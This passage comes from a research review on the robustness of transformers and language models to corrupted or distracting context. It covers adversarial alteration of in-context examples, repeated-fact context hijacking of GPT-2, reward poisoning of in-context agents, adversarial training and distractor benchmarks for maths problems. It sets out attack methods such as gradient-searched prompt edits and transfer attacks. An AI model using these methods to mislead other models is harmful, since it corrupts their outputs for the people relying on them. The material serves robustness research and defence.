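Anwar and colleagues prove that, for random inputs, replacing any one pair is enough with probability 1 at every stage of training. If the attacker cannot change the pair's output, a similar formula gives the required input.

### Why larger transformers also fail

These formulas do not apply to GPT-2-style transformers, which have softmax attention and several layers. For these models, Anwar and colleagues used gradient descent to search for damaging values in prompts of 40 pairs with 20-dimensional inputs. In eight-layer models, altering one input brought the prediction very close to the attacker's target. An attacker who altered only outputs usually had to change several pairs to get that close.

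The prompts contained enough information to find the true w despite such attacks. With ten altered pairs, the true w still fits the other 30 exactly, while any other w can fit at most 29 (the ten altered pairs and 19 of the true ones). Choosing the w that fits the most pairs would therefore give the right answer, but finding it is a hard search problem. The models had also trained only on prompts in which every pair was true. Like the networks trained on unchanging coins, they were never rewarded for allowing for other cases.

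Random errors seem to do less damage than errors chosen by an attacker. In *Can Transformers Learn Sequential Function Classes In Context?*, Campbell, Guo and colleagues (2023) replaced outputs in the prompt with random values. A small GPT-2-style model still learned from its context when fewer than half of the outputs were random. But each output in their task was also the next input, so the true values still appeared in the prompt as inputs.

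More layers did not consistently protect Anwar and colleagues' models. Longer prompts helped if the attacker could alter a fixed number of pairs, but not if the attacker could alter a fixed proportion. In *Impact of Positional Encoding*, He and Xing (2025) similarly found that, with a fixed limit on the total change to the prompt, longer prompts narrowed the gap between training and test error in a one-layer softmax transformer. A trainable encoding of each pair's position widened that gap, especially under attack. The order of the pairs carries no information in regression, so the encoding could only add error.

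### Training on altered examples

Anwar and colleagues then used adversarial training, attacking the current model on each prompt with five steps of gradient descent. They altered either one or three pairs per prompt during training and tested the models on attacks that altered more pairs.

Training on one altered input per prompt made the models more robust to attacks that altered seven or more. For attacks on outputs, training on three altered pairs worked better than training on one. The models probably learned something about discounting pairs that disagree with the rest, which would work for several false pairs as well as for one. Training against one type of attack gave only modest protection against the other. Training on altered prompts from the start for 500,000 steps worked about as well as adding 100,000 such steps to a normally trained model.

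Models trained against altered inputs performed very slightly worse on clean prompts, and those trained against altered outputs performed moderately worse. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies a related setting in which attackers alter the query and leave the examples clean. There, adversarial training can make a deep enough linear transformer as robust as possible on new tasks, which standard training cannot, but it can also provably lower clean accuracy, even with unlimited data.

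Training for robustness raises error on clean prompts much more in one-layer linear attention than in GPT-2-style models, because linear attention cannot single out a false pair. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) derives the weights that the linear model learns when an attacker adds pairs with altered inputs to the end of the prompt. The derivation minimises an upper bound on the attacked loss, which is easier to analyse than the loss itself. With 40 clean pairs, three altered ones, 20-dimensional inputs, and an attacker who can move each input by about its own typical length, the formula shows W falling from 0.67 times the identity matrix to 0.29 times. The model becomes more robust by shrinking all its answers towards zero. On clean prompts of the same length, its mean squared error would rise from 6.6 to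 10.9, compared with 20 for a model that always answers zero. The small increase in clean error in GPT-2-style models suggests that they learned a better method.

Fu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error under attack. Its attack-dependent term grows in proportion to

$$\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}$$

where $M_{\text{train}}$ and $M_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of altered pairs in training and testing. Training on about √M altered pairs therefore keeps the bound at the same order of magnitude when the attacker alters M, so ten might do for a hundred. But the full bound is always at least four times the error of answering zero. It describes how the damage could grow and does not establish that the trained model is accurate.

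A different architecture can make a model better at ignoring false examples. In *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared linear attention with Mamba, a network whose gates can reduce an example's influence to almost nothing. They trained one-layer versions of both on classification prompts in which 60% of the examples had unreliable labels and a telltale pattern in the input. Linear attention failed once more than half the examples in a test prompt were corrupted, while Mamba's error stayed below 1% even when almost 80% were. On film reviews with "James Bond" as the telltale phrase, a three-layer Mamba had a smaller advantage, with 73.9% accuracy against 70.0% for linear attention. The gap narrowed to 72.0% against 69.8% when the corrupted examples came right before the query, because the gates favour recent examples. If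 an attacker left no recognisable pattern, the corrupted examples would presumably be harder to filter out.

### Attacks made for one model and used on another

An attacker without access to a model might prepare the altered pairs on a different one. Anwar and colleagues found that this worked well between models with three or six layers, even when they were trained separately. It worked poorly between larger models, including those that differed only in their random training seed. The larger models made similar predictions on ordinary prompts but responded differently to altered ones, which suggests they had learned different methods.

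Poor transfer between models gives only limited protection against these attacks. When the researchers used their formulas for attacking linear attention on GPT-2-style models, the predictions missed the attacker's target but moved far from the truth. An attacker who only wants to cause errors may therefore not need a copy of the model.

The same test also provides evidence on whether these transformers carry out gradient descent or ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, as some earlier researchers had argued. If they did, an attack on one of these methods should have the same effect on the transformer. Mostly it did not, and the predictions of transformers and least squares differed more as the attacker's target moved further from the true answer.

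### True examples that still flip the answer

A context can mislead a model even if every statement in it is true. GPT-2 normally completes "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "tennis". Li, Zhang and colleagues put copies of "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing basketball" before this prompt in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025). The 12-layer GPT-2 switched to "basketball" after two copies, the 24-layer version after eight and the 36-layer version after eleven.

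To explain this, they study a task in which each input is labelled +1 or −1, depending on which side of a hidden boundary it lies on. The boundary differs between prompts but is always close to one that the model can memorise. During training, each prompt contains n varied and correctly labelled examples. At test time, the attacker takes the nearest point to the query just across the boundary, labels it correctly, and fills the prompt with N copies of it. The model must classify the original query, which is very similar to the copied point but has the opposite label.

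The argument has three steps:

1. A linear transformer with L layers can carry out L steps of gradient descent on its examples, starting from the memorised boundary.
2. For the training prompts, the best step size is of order 1/(nL), ignoring logarithmic factors. Deeper models and models trained on longer prompts take smaller steps.
3. At test time, each step moves the model's prediction for the repeated point closer to that point's label. With d-dimensional inputs, the share of the original difference that remains after L steps is roughly

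$$\left(1-\frac{Nd}{nL}\right)^{L}$$

The query lies next to the repeated point, so its prediction moves by the same amount. Theorem 4.5 uses this share to give an upper bound on the error rate, which rises with the number of copies and falls with depth and with the length of the training prompts. When N is small compared with n, the copies have almost no effect (Lemma 4.4). In tests on trained linear transformers, accuracy dropped towards 50% as the number of copies grew, but more slowly in deeper models and in those trained on longer prompts.

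The formula implies only a small benefit from depth. If Nd/n is 0.5 and the hidden factors are ignored, the remaining share is 0.50 with one layer, 0.60 with eight, and at most 0.61 at any depth. A benefit this small does not easily explain the rise from two copies to eleven in GPT-2. The three GPT-2 models also differ in width and total size, so the extra layers may not be the main reason for the rise.

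The theorem also rests on strong assumptions. The attention is linear, the trained model carries out the best possible gradient descent with equal steps in all directions, and n is large compared with d², dL and Nd. The hidden boundary never points more than 90 degrees away from the memorised one, and the query's distance from it is uniformly distributed.

Repeating an example would not mislead an ideal predictor, because the labels contain no noise and a second copy adds no information. Gradient descent, however, gives each copy the same weight as a new example. Depth helps here but did not in Anwar and colleagues' experiments, possibly because the attacker's label here can only be +1 or −1. This limits the effect of each copy, and small steps reduce it further. In regression, the attacker could make a false value as large as necessary.

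### Falsified rewards

The same kind of attack works on in-context reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error within a prompt. The context records past actions and the rewards they earned, and the model uses this record to choose its next action. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) let an attacker falsify some of the recorded rewards, but still score the agent on the true ones.

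They start with the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which other researchers had trained to name the best action from a record of interactions. Their adversarially trained version, AT-DPT, adds a further stage:

1. Sample 200 tasks and give each its own attacker.
2. Let the agent act in every task. At 40% of the steps, on average, it sees a reward chosen by the attacker.
3. Update each attacker by reinforcement learning to lower the agent's true reward, with a penalty for changing the rewards by more than a set budget.
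4. Train the agent to name the best action from the falsified record. This requires someone to supply the best action.
5. Repeat, for 20 rounds in the simplest tasks and 400 in a small grid world.

The simplest task is a bandit, a choice between five options ("arms") whose average rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the best arm has an average reward of 0.9 and the attacker subtracts 2 from the reward at 40% of the steps. The arm's observed average falls to 0.1, so an arm with an average of 0.5 looks better. But most of the best arm's rewards still cluster around 0.9, and the altered ones cluster around −1.1, which is too low to be the average of any arm in this family of tasks. A model trained on such records can learn to ignore the lower cluster.

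The table gives regret for two kinds of bandit and the reward earned for Darkroom2, a grid world with two goals. Regret here is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. In the linear bandit, the arms' rewards depend on shared features. Each model faces attackers trained against that type of model.

| Task | DPT, clean | AT-DPT, clean | DPT, attacked | AT-DPT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
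| Bandit (regret, lower is better) | 11.5 | 13.0 | 59.4 | 24.2 |
| Linear bandit (regret, lower is better) | 3.4 | 3.9 | 71.4 | 2.5 |
| Darkroom2 (reward, higher is better) | 306.8 | 267.4 | 143.5 | 242.2 |

AT-DPT did much better than the undefended model under attack, but it earned 13% less reward in Darkroom2 when there was no attack. In the bandit task, it also beat a standard algorithm designed for corrupted rewards, which had a regret of 86.0 against the same attackers. In Miniworld, where the agent navigates a 3D room from images, AT-DPT earned 104.8 under attack and PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, earned 83.5, though PPO did slightly better without an attack. Adversarial training didn't help against random changes to the bandit rewards, where regret was 38.7 for AT-DPT and 37.2 for DPT.

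AT-DPT's protection did not extend to a new kind of attacker. It was trained against attackers that made the same change to an arm's reward throughout an episode. When Sasnauskas and colleagues used an attacker that adapts to the agent's behaviour, AT-DPT's regret in the bandit task rose from 22.8 to 88.1, close to the undefended model's 97.9. Training against adaptive attackers reduced it to 37.1 but raised regret without an attack from 13.8 to 21.3. Regression models trained on one altered pair could cope with seven, but those attacks differed only in the number of pairs altered.

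### How far the results carry to language models

Language models have some protection that these small transformers lack. Their training text contains many errors and contradictions, so they may have learned that examples can be wrong. They can also use facts stored in their weights, whereas a regression model can infer w only from the pairs. An attacker who has to write text cannot make one example arbitrarily large, so the proof that a single pair can produce any answer does not apply to them, although a single sentence can still do harm.

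Fu and colleagues trained five language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to resist short strings of adversarial tokens. In all five, the success of longer strings rose with the ratio √M_test/M_train, as the theory of adversarial training suggests. With other methods of finding the strings, the relationship held in only some models. Defences against planted instructions face a similar difficulty, because an attacker can change methods after training.

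The most direct application is to tabular foundation models, which perform regression or classification by predicting a missing column in a table from labelled rows in their context. Anyone who can edit a row can attack them. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports a defence that changes only the rows in the context, not the model's weights.

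## One irrelevant sentence in a school maths problem

A single unneeded sentence can make a language model fail a maths problem that it would otherwise solve. Shi and colleagues measured this in 2023 with a test they named GSM-IC. They started from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that need only basic arithmetic, and chose 100 that at least one method of prompting could solve. They then inserted an irrelevant sentence just before the question. Here is a problem of the same kind:

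> Priya buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 7 pencils. *Priya's cousin buys 9 notebooks.* How many pencils does Priya have left?

The answer is 29 whatever the cousin buys. Shi and colleagues varied three features of the added sentence: whether its topic matched the problem, whether it named someone connected to a person in the problem, and whether its number was within a factor of ten of one in the problem or its solution. The notebook sentence is the harder version on all three, while "The shoe size of Tom is 5,000" would be the easier one. Topic mattered most. With a standard prompt, one model solved 63.1% of problems with a related sentence and 80.7% with an unrelated one. A connected name lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and a number of similar size lowered it by about 4.

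The combinations produced 58,052 variants, of which the researchers tested 4,000, or about 40 for each original problem. They report the share of variants solved and also a strict score, the share of original problems for which the model solved every variant. They compared four ways of prompting:

- In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt includes a worked example that reasons step by step.
- In zero-shot chain of thought, there is no example, only a request to think step by step.
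- In least-to-most prompting, the worked example first splits the problem into smaller questions.
- In program prompting, the worked example is a short Python program, and a computer runs the program that the model writes.

The table gives percentages for code-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, with the strict score in brackets. The last two columns show two remedies.

| Prompting method | Clean | Irrelevant sentence | Same, with instruction to ignore it | Same, with vote over 20 solutions |
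|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95 | 72.4 (6) | 77.8 (15) | 88.1 (30) |
| Least-to-most | 94 | 77.5 (18) | 80.6 (25) | 93.4 (45) |
| Program | 83 | 54.4 (5) | 56.7 (6) | 74.6 (13) |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 44 | 29.0 (1) | 30.5 (1) | 64.3 (1) |

Some of the errors came from using the irrelevant number. In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts two months, and a neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. With least-to-most prompting, the model used the 10 and calculated a yearly soap bill of $960 instead of $48. With chain-of-thought prompting, it did not use the 10 but still answered $96.

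The strict score overstates the effect of distraction because it also counts mistakes unrelated to the irrelevant sentence, and the model has about 40 chances to make one. Jia and Liang's worst-of-five attack has the same flaw. The choice of problems probably also inflates the ordinary gap a little. Shi and colleagues kept problems that a model had already solved, perhaps sometimes by luck, and such luck would not carry over to a reworded version.

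### What better prompting recovered

The instruction in the table reads "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." It recovered 5.4 of the 22.6 points lost with chain-of-thought prompting. A worked example that itself contained an irrelevant sentence recovered 4.4 points. Neither remedy lowered accuracy much on ordinary GSM8K problems. The instruction changed chain-of-thought accuracy from 60.3% to 58.8% and least-to-most accuracy from 59.8% to 60.3%.

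Using four worked examples instead of one raised chain-of-thought accuracy on ordinary problems from 60.3% to 66.3%. But it lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 70.6% on problems that had an irrelevant sentence and needed more than two steps, when the prompt also included the instruction to ignore irrelevant information. Shi and colleagues suspect that the model was overfitting to the longer prompt.

Self-consistency, which samples several solutions with some randomness and takes the most common answer, was the most effective remedy. Voting over 20 solutions also helped on clean problems, so the fair comparison is the gap in accuracy between clean and distracted problems. This gap shrank from 22.6 points to 7.9 with chain-of-thought prompting and from 16.5 to 5.6 with least-to-most prompting. Voting corrects scattered errors but fails when most of the solutions contain the same mistake. With either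 prompting method, at least one of the 20 solutions was right for 99.7% of the distracted problems, so the remaining difficulty was choosing the right answer.

### GSM-NoOp and the argument about reasoning

Most irrelevant sentences in GSM-IC are about other people or other things. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) instead adds clauses about the quantities in the problem. In its best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

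The researchers built the GSM-NoOp test by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers and generating 50 versions of each. Every model they tested lost accuracy when they added an irrelevant clause. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and Phi-3-mini, a small model, from 80.7% to 18.0%. The early reasoning model o1-preview, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. The paper reports a drop of up to 65%, which appears to be in percentage points and to compare Phi-3-mini's score with its 83.7% on the original GSM8K problems.

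Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that language models match problems to patterns in their training data rather than reasoning formally. They observed that models tended to turn statements into operations regardless of meaning, such as multiplying whenever a problem mentioned a discount. Worked examples helped less than they had on GSM-IC. Showing models eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause made no clear difference for some, although a few weaker models improved a great deal. Showing them eight solved problems with other irrelevant clauses did not change Llama-3-8B's performance and made Phi-3's slightly worse.

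Some critics have questioned the paper's statistics, but mainly for its separate finding that accuracy falls when only names and numbers change. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 models and found a significant change in only eight. In half of those, larger numbers in the new problems could explain the change. They did not examine the irrelevant clauses, where the drops are far larger.

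A sensible reader might consider the clause relevant. Someone who mentions that five kiwis were small may want to leave them out of the count, because there is otherwise little reason to mention their size. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March 2026) tested this reading. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released GSM-NoOp, so the retest used 945 new clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 then screened them for relevance and kept only the 117 it classed as irrelevant. For example, it kept a bulk discount that did not apply to the quantity in the question, but rejected a remark that some of a basketball player's three-point shots were later found to be worth two.

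With all 945 clauses, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. With the 117 clauses, it fell by 0 to 2 points for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and none of these drops was statistically significant. GPT-4o was also tested in the original study, so its drop must have nearly disappeared because of the choice of clauses, not two years of progress.

However, a language model decided which clauses to filter out as ambiguous, so it may have removed exactly those that confuse language models, whether or not they would confuse people. Claude Opus, as a second judge, kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, though the drops remained insignificant. A sample of 117 questions can rule out a 30-point drop but not one of two or three points. It is also hard to argue that some of the original clauses are ambiguous. One problem lists today's prices, mentions that they were 10%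 lower last year, before inflation, and asks for Liam's bill today. The model o1-preview took 10% off today's prices and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, rebuilt the test with controls. Claude Opus 4.7 generated three clauses for each template, and a person chose one that did not affect the answer but could plausibly distract. For comparison, Qu and Gomes also wrote neutral clauses with the same numbers, and others with no digits. The table shows how many points the models' scores fell with each type of clause when they reasoned step by step.

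| Model | Neutral clause, no digits | Neutral clause, same numbers | Distracting clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 5.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3 | 7.6 | 30.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 15.6 |

Extra text alone did almost no harm, and an extra number did a little. Most of the damage came from wording that suggests a calculation. This fits both explanations. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models' training problems contained only necessary information. In such problems, using every number helps a model reach the right answer, just as counting every flip helps a predictor trained on coins whose bias never changes. Whether to call this habit pattern matching or a reasonable guess about the questioner's intentions is partly a choice of words. It would help to know how often people make the same mistakes on the same clauses.

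The drops in accuracy do not show that models cannot reason, since Llama-3.3-70B still solved 78% of the problems with distracting clauses. Qu and Gomes trace its failures to the stage at which it chooses operations. Doubling the output of 134 attention heads at that stage led the model to solve about half of the problems it had failed, compared with 19% for randomly chosen heads.

Reasoning models remained vulnerable in a harder test. In *DAGGER*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026) added an average of 2.7 distractors to each of a set of school maths problems in Bangla. The distractors included facts about other people, unneeded properties of the same objects, and events that were planned and then cancelled. On one of two problem sets, the accuracy of the reasoning model Qwen 3 8B fell from 88.0% to 70.5%, while its average output grew from 2,074 tokens to 3,662. Gemma 3 12B, which answered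 with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, fell from 76.8% to 54.3%. These are small models working in a language with relatively little training text, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### GSM-DC: distractors in controlled numbers

GSM-IC and GSM-NoOp add a single sentence or clause and check only the final answer. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, which controls the number of distractors and reasoning steps and checks every step of the solution. A program generates each problem as a directed acyclic graph. The nodes are quantities, and an arrow from one to another means that the second depends on the first. The arrows never form a loop, so the quantities can always be calculated in some order.

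1. The program creates a graph and picks out the solution path, the ordered set of quantities needed for the answer.
2. It adds distractor nodes. An arrow may run from a needed quantity to a distractor but never back, so the distractors cannot change the answer.
3. It turns each quantity into a sentence with a template and shuffles the sentences.

For example, a park has 3 oaks, one more pine than oaks, and four times as many birches as pines, and the problem is to find the number of birches. One distractor might be that there are 4 elms. A more tempting one might define the number of willows as the sum of the oaks, pines and birches. To keep numbers small, GSM-DC uses arithmetic modulo 5, which replaces each number with its remainder after division by 5. The park has 4 pines, and four times 4 is 16, which leaves a remainder of 1, so the answer is 1 birch.

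A parser gives each solution three pass-or-fail scores. A solution passes on path accuracy if it uses every needed quantity and no others, even if the arithmetic is wrong. Step accuracy also requires every equation to be correct. Answer accuracy checks only the final number. A solution that calculates the number of willows fails on path accuracy even if it ends with the right number of birches. A solution that uses the right quantities but gives four times 4 as 2 passes on path accuracy and fails on step accuracy.

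Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with two to five steps and 1 to 15 distractors, with five worked examples in each prompt. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. The researchers describe the error rate E for m distractors and s steps with a power law:

$$E(m,s)\propto m^{\delta(s)}$$

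For Grok-3-Beta, the reported exponent δ is about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems. Doubling the number of distractors would then multiply the error rate by 1.08 at two steps and by 1.40 at five.

This formula is a rough description at best. An exponent of 0.49 implies that going from 1 to 15 distractors multiplies the error rate by 3.8, but Grok-3-Beta's error rate on five-step problems rose only from 57% to 81%, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.13. The high error rate with just one distractor also suggests that much of the difficulty came from other causes, such as the unusual arithmetic and the strict solution format. Answer accuracy stayed higher than the other two scores.

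### Training on weak and strong distractors

Yang and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on 30,000 problems with up to 15 steps. They tested it on problems of the same lengths (in distribution) and on problems with 16 to 22 steps (out of distribution). They updated all the model's weights because this worked better than LoRA, a method that uses less compute by training only a small set of added weights.

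The training sets differed in how many distractors each problem contained. Two-step problems had at most two distractors in the weak set and five or more in the strong set. The program limits the size of the graph, so longer problems leave less room for distractors. Problems with more than 15 steps had none in the weak set and two or more in the strong set. The table gives step accuracy in percent.

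| Training problems | Distractors, up to 15 steps | Distractors, 16–22 steps | Clean, up to 15 steps | Clean, 16–22 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 35.9 | 13.2 | 82.0 | 17.1 |
| Weak distractors | 64.8 | 6.9 | 67.3 | 7.1 |
| Medium distractors | 65.8 | 7.2 | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Strong distractors | 78.0 | 18.6 | 82.3 | 19.9 |
| Mixture of all three | 73.2 | 15.3 | 78.1 | 15.6 |

Training on strong distractors gave the best result in every column. It reduced the in-distribution gap from 46 points to 4 without lowering accuracy on clean problems. Weak distractors produced a smaller gap of 2.5 points, but only because accuracy on clean problems fell by 15 points. Yang and colleagues do not explain this drop. The mixture did worse than strong distractors alone, so they conclude that difficulty matters more than variety. Similarly, Anwar and colleagues' regression models resisted attacks on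 outputs better after training on three altered pairs than after training on one.

The separate scores show that distractors mainly affected the model's choice of quantities. On problems with up to 15 steps, the model trained on clean problems had a path accuracy of 41.3% and a step accuracy of 35.9%. It therefore chose the wrong quantities in 58.7% of cases, and chose the right ones but made an arithmetic mistake in another 5.4%. Training on the mixture reduced these figures to 25.3% and 1.5%, so it also made the model's arithmetic more reliable.

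None of the training sets helped much with longer problems. Even the best model solved fewer than one in five problems with 16 to 22 steps, with or without distractors. Most of that failure comes from the length of the solution, not from irrelevant context. The experiment covers only one small model and one artificial style of problem.

### Checking each step during the search

On GSM-IC, the right answer was almost always among 20 sampled solutions, so a better way to choose between them might improve accuracy. Yang and colleagues used a process reward model, a second network that scores unfinished solutions. They trained it on solutions written by a fine-tuned model. The parser found the first mistake in each solution, then labelled the steps before it good and that step and all later ones bad. Some mistakes were arithmetic errors and others were uses of irrelevant quantities.

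The scores then guide a tree search. The language model proposes several next steps, the reward model scores each partial solution, and the search continues from the best ones until a solution is complete. This can stop a solution from building on a distractor, whereas a majority vote compares only finished answers.

For the model trained on strong distractors, the search raised step accuracy from 18.6% to 24.2% on the longer problems, but only from 78.0% to 79.5% on problems of familiar length. The model trained on medium distractors gained the most on longer problems, 6.3 points. The model trained on clean problems gained only 0.5 points on familiar lengths, so the search was no substitute for training on distractors. Yang and colleagues compared the search with the model's ordinary output, which uses less computation. A majority vote over the same number of samples would have been a fairer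 comparison.

Al Nazi and colleagues instead have the model write the graph itself. In their method, DAGGER, the model lists each quantity in the problem, marks whether it is a distractor, and specifies the calculations for a program to carry out. They trained Gemma 3 models on 3,000 correct graphs written by GPT-4.1, then used reinforcement learning to reward valid graphs and right answers. They added no distractors to the training problems.

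With distractors, the trained model scored 64.0%, compared with 54.3% for Gemma 3 12B using chain-of-thought prompting on the same problem set. Asking the untrained model for a graph had already cut the gap between clean and distractor accuracy from 22.5 points to 12.7, but had also reduced clean accuracy from 76.8% to 60.4%. Training raised clean accuracy to 78.4% and left a gap of 14.4 points, so the narrower gap came from the graph format and the higher accuracy from the training. The trained model's answers on the Bangla problems averaged 359 tokens, compared with about 3,100 for Qwen 3 8B.

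## Meaningless words before an exam question

The dispute over GSM-NoOp is about whether its extra clauses are irrelevant. Invented words avoid this problem because they have no meaning that could affect the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues put thousands of strings such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa" in front of exam questions. As mentioned earlier, gains on some questions nearly cancelled losses on others.

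The researchers built a vocabulary of 10,000 random strings of three to eight letters, leaving out any that are common in English. From it they sampled ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each, or about 21,000 characters. They put the context in a separate user message before the question. The questions came from the benchmarks MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA (short factual questions). They used 190 questions from GPQA and 500 from each of the others.

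The researchers tested eight models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, or at its lowest setting where that was impossible. Because answers vary from run to run, they asked each model every question 20 times without context and twice with each of the ten contexts, collecting 67,600 answers per model.

### Instability and worst-tail degradation

Let $s_{i0}$ be a model's chance of answering question i correctly without context, and $s_{ij}$ its chance with context j. With M contexts, the average change on question i is

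$$\Delta_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}s_{ij}-s_{i0}$$

A negative value means that the contexts did harm, so the sign is the reverse of the clean–attacked gap. Instability (INS) averages the size of these changes over all N questions, and worst-tail degradation (WTD) averages the losses among the worst-hit K%:

$$\text{INS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|,\qquad \text{WTD}_K=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\Delta_{(\ell)},\qquad m=\left\lceil\frac{KN}{100}\right\rceil$$

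Here $\Delta_{(1)}$ is the most negative change, $\Delta_{(2)}$ the next, and so on. Zhang and colleagues set K to 10. Suppose a test has five questions:

| Question | Success without context | Success with context | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 90% | 40% | −50 |
| 3 | 50% | 90% | +40 |
| 4 | 20% | 30% | +10 |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Average accuracy is 52% in both columns, but INS is (0 + 50 + 40 + 10 + 0) / 5 = 20 points. The worst tenth of five questions rounds up to one question, so WTD is 50 points.

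Both measures average over the contexts first. If one context lowers the success rate on a question by 30 points and another raises it by 30, the two effects cancel out. INS can therefore understate the effect of any single context.

### Correcting for chance

Chance inflates both measures. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, with or without the invented words. Its scores in two sets of 20 attempts would still differ by 12.5 percentage points on average. INS ignores the direction of these differences, so they cannot cancel out across questions. If every question on a test were like this one, INS would be about 12.5 points even though the invented words had no effect. WTD would be about 28 points, because it uses only the worst tenth of the questions, which in this case would be the unluckiest ones.

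Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise floor with a bootstrap, a method that resamples data already collected. It uses only the 20 answers that the model gave to each question without context:

1. Draw 20 of these answers at random, allowing repeats, to stand in for the clean runs.
2. Draw ten pairs from the same 20 answers to stand in for the runs with the ten contexts.
3. Calculate INS and WTD as if the experiment were real. Both sets of answers have the same source, so any difference between them is due to chance.
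4. Repeat this 1,000 times and subtract the average INS and WTD from the observed values.

For gpt-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, chance accounted for about half of the observed INS and WTD. INS was 4.6 points, and subtracting the noise floor of 2.2 leaves 2.4. Correcting for noise reduced WTD from 20.6 points to 10.0.

The subtraction probably removes too much. Noise raises INS on questions where the true change is near zero, but it roughly cancels out on a question whose success rate really drops by 50 points. The corrected INS of gpt-oss-120b on GPQA is impossible. It is 1.2 points, although the model's average accuracy changed by 2.1 points, and the average size of the changes can't be smaller than the size of their average.

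To check WTD, the researchers split each question's answers in half. They used one half to pick the worst tenth of the questions and the other to measure the loss on them, so that bad luck in the first half could not carry over into the measurement. This gave a higher WTD than the bootstrap in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The 95% confidence interval lay above zero in all 32.

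### Results for eight models

The table gives the noise-corrected figures for two of the benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, change in accuracy | MMLU-Pro, INS | MMLU-Pro, WTD | GPQA, change in accuracy | GPQA, INS | GPQA, WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| gpt-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
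| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

gpt-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, and its WTD never exceeded 12.2. Mistral Large 3 lost only 3 points of accuracy on GPQA, but its success rate on the worst-hit tenth of the questions fell by an average of 53.2 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest INS, 13.6 points, and its accuracy on GPQA rose by 8.5 points. Some losses also showed in average accuracy, as when DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA.

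The tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that degraded most together accounted for 88.3% of the total change.

One question that gpt-5.4 got wrong after the invented words was "Compute 22 / 2 + 9". It opened its reply with "A. 19" both with and without the context. Without the context, it then worked out the sum and corrected itself to 20, but with the context it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. Another question asked which of several vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry. The model chose Z, which is not a vowel, without the context and correctly chose E with it. In a sample of large drops, a second model classed 61.6% of the new errors on MMLU-Pro as calculation slips and 96.0% of those on SimpleQA as false facts.

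On MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so the invented words probably did not give a hint that a sensible reader could use, which would have affected the same questions in different models. Noisy measurements can hide a real correlation, but on MMLU-Pro two halves of the same model's answers correlated at 0.73 on average, so a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have appeared as at least 0.22. A developer therefore cannot find a model's fragile questions by testing another model.

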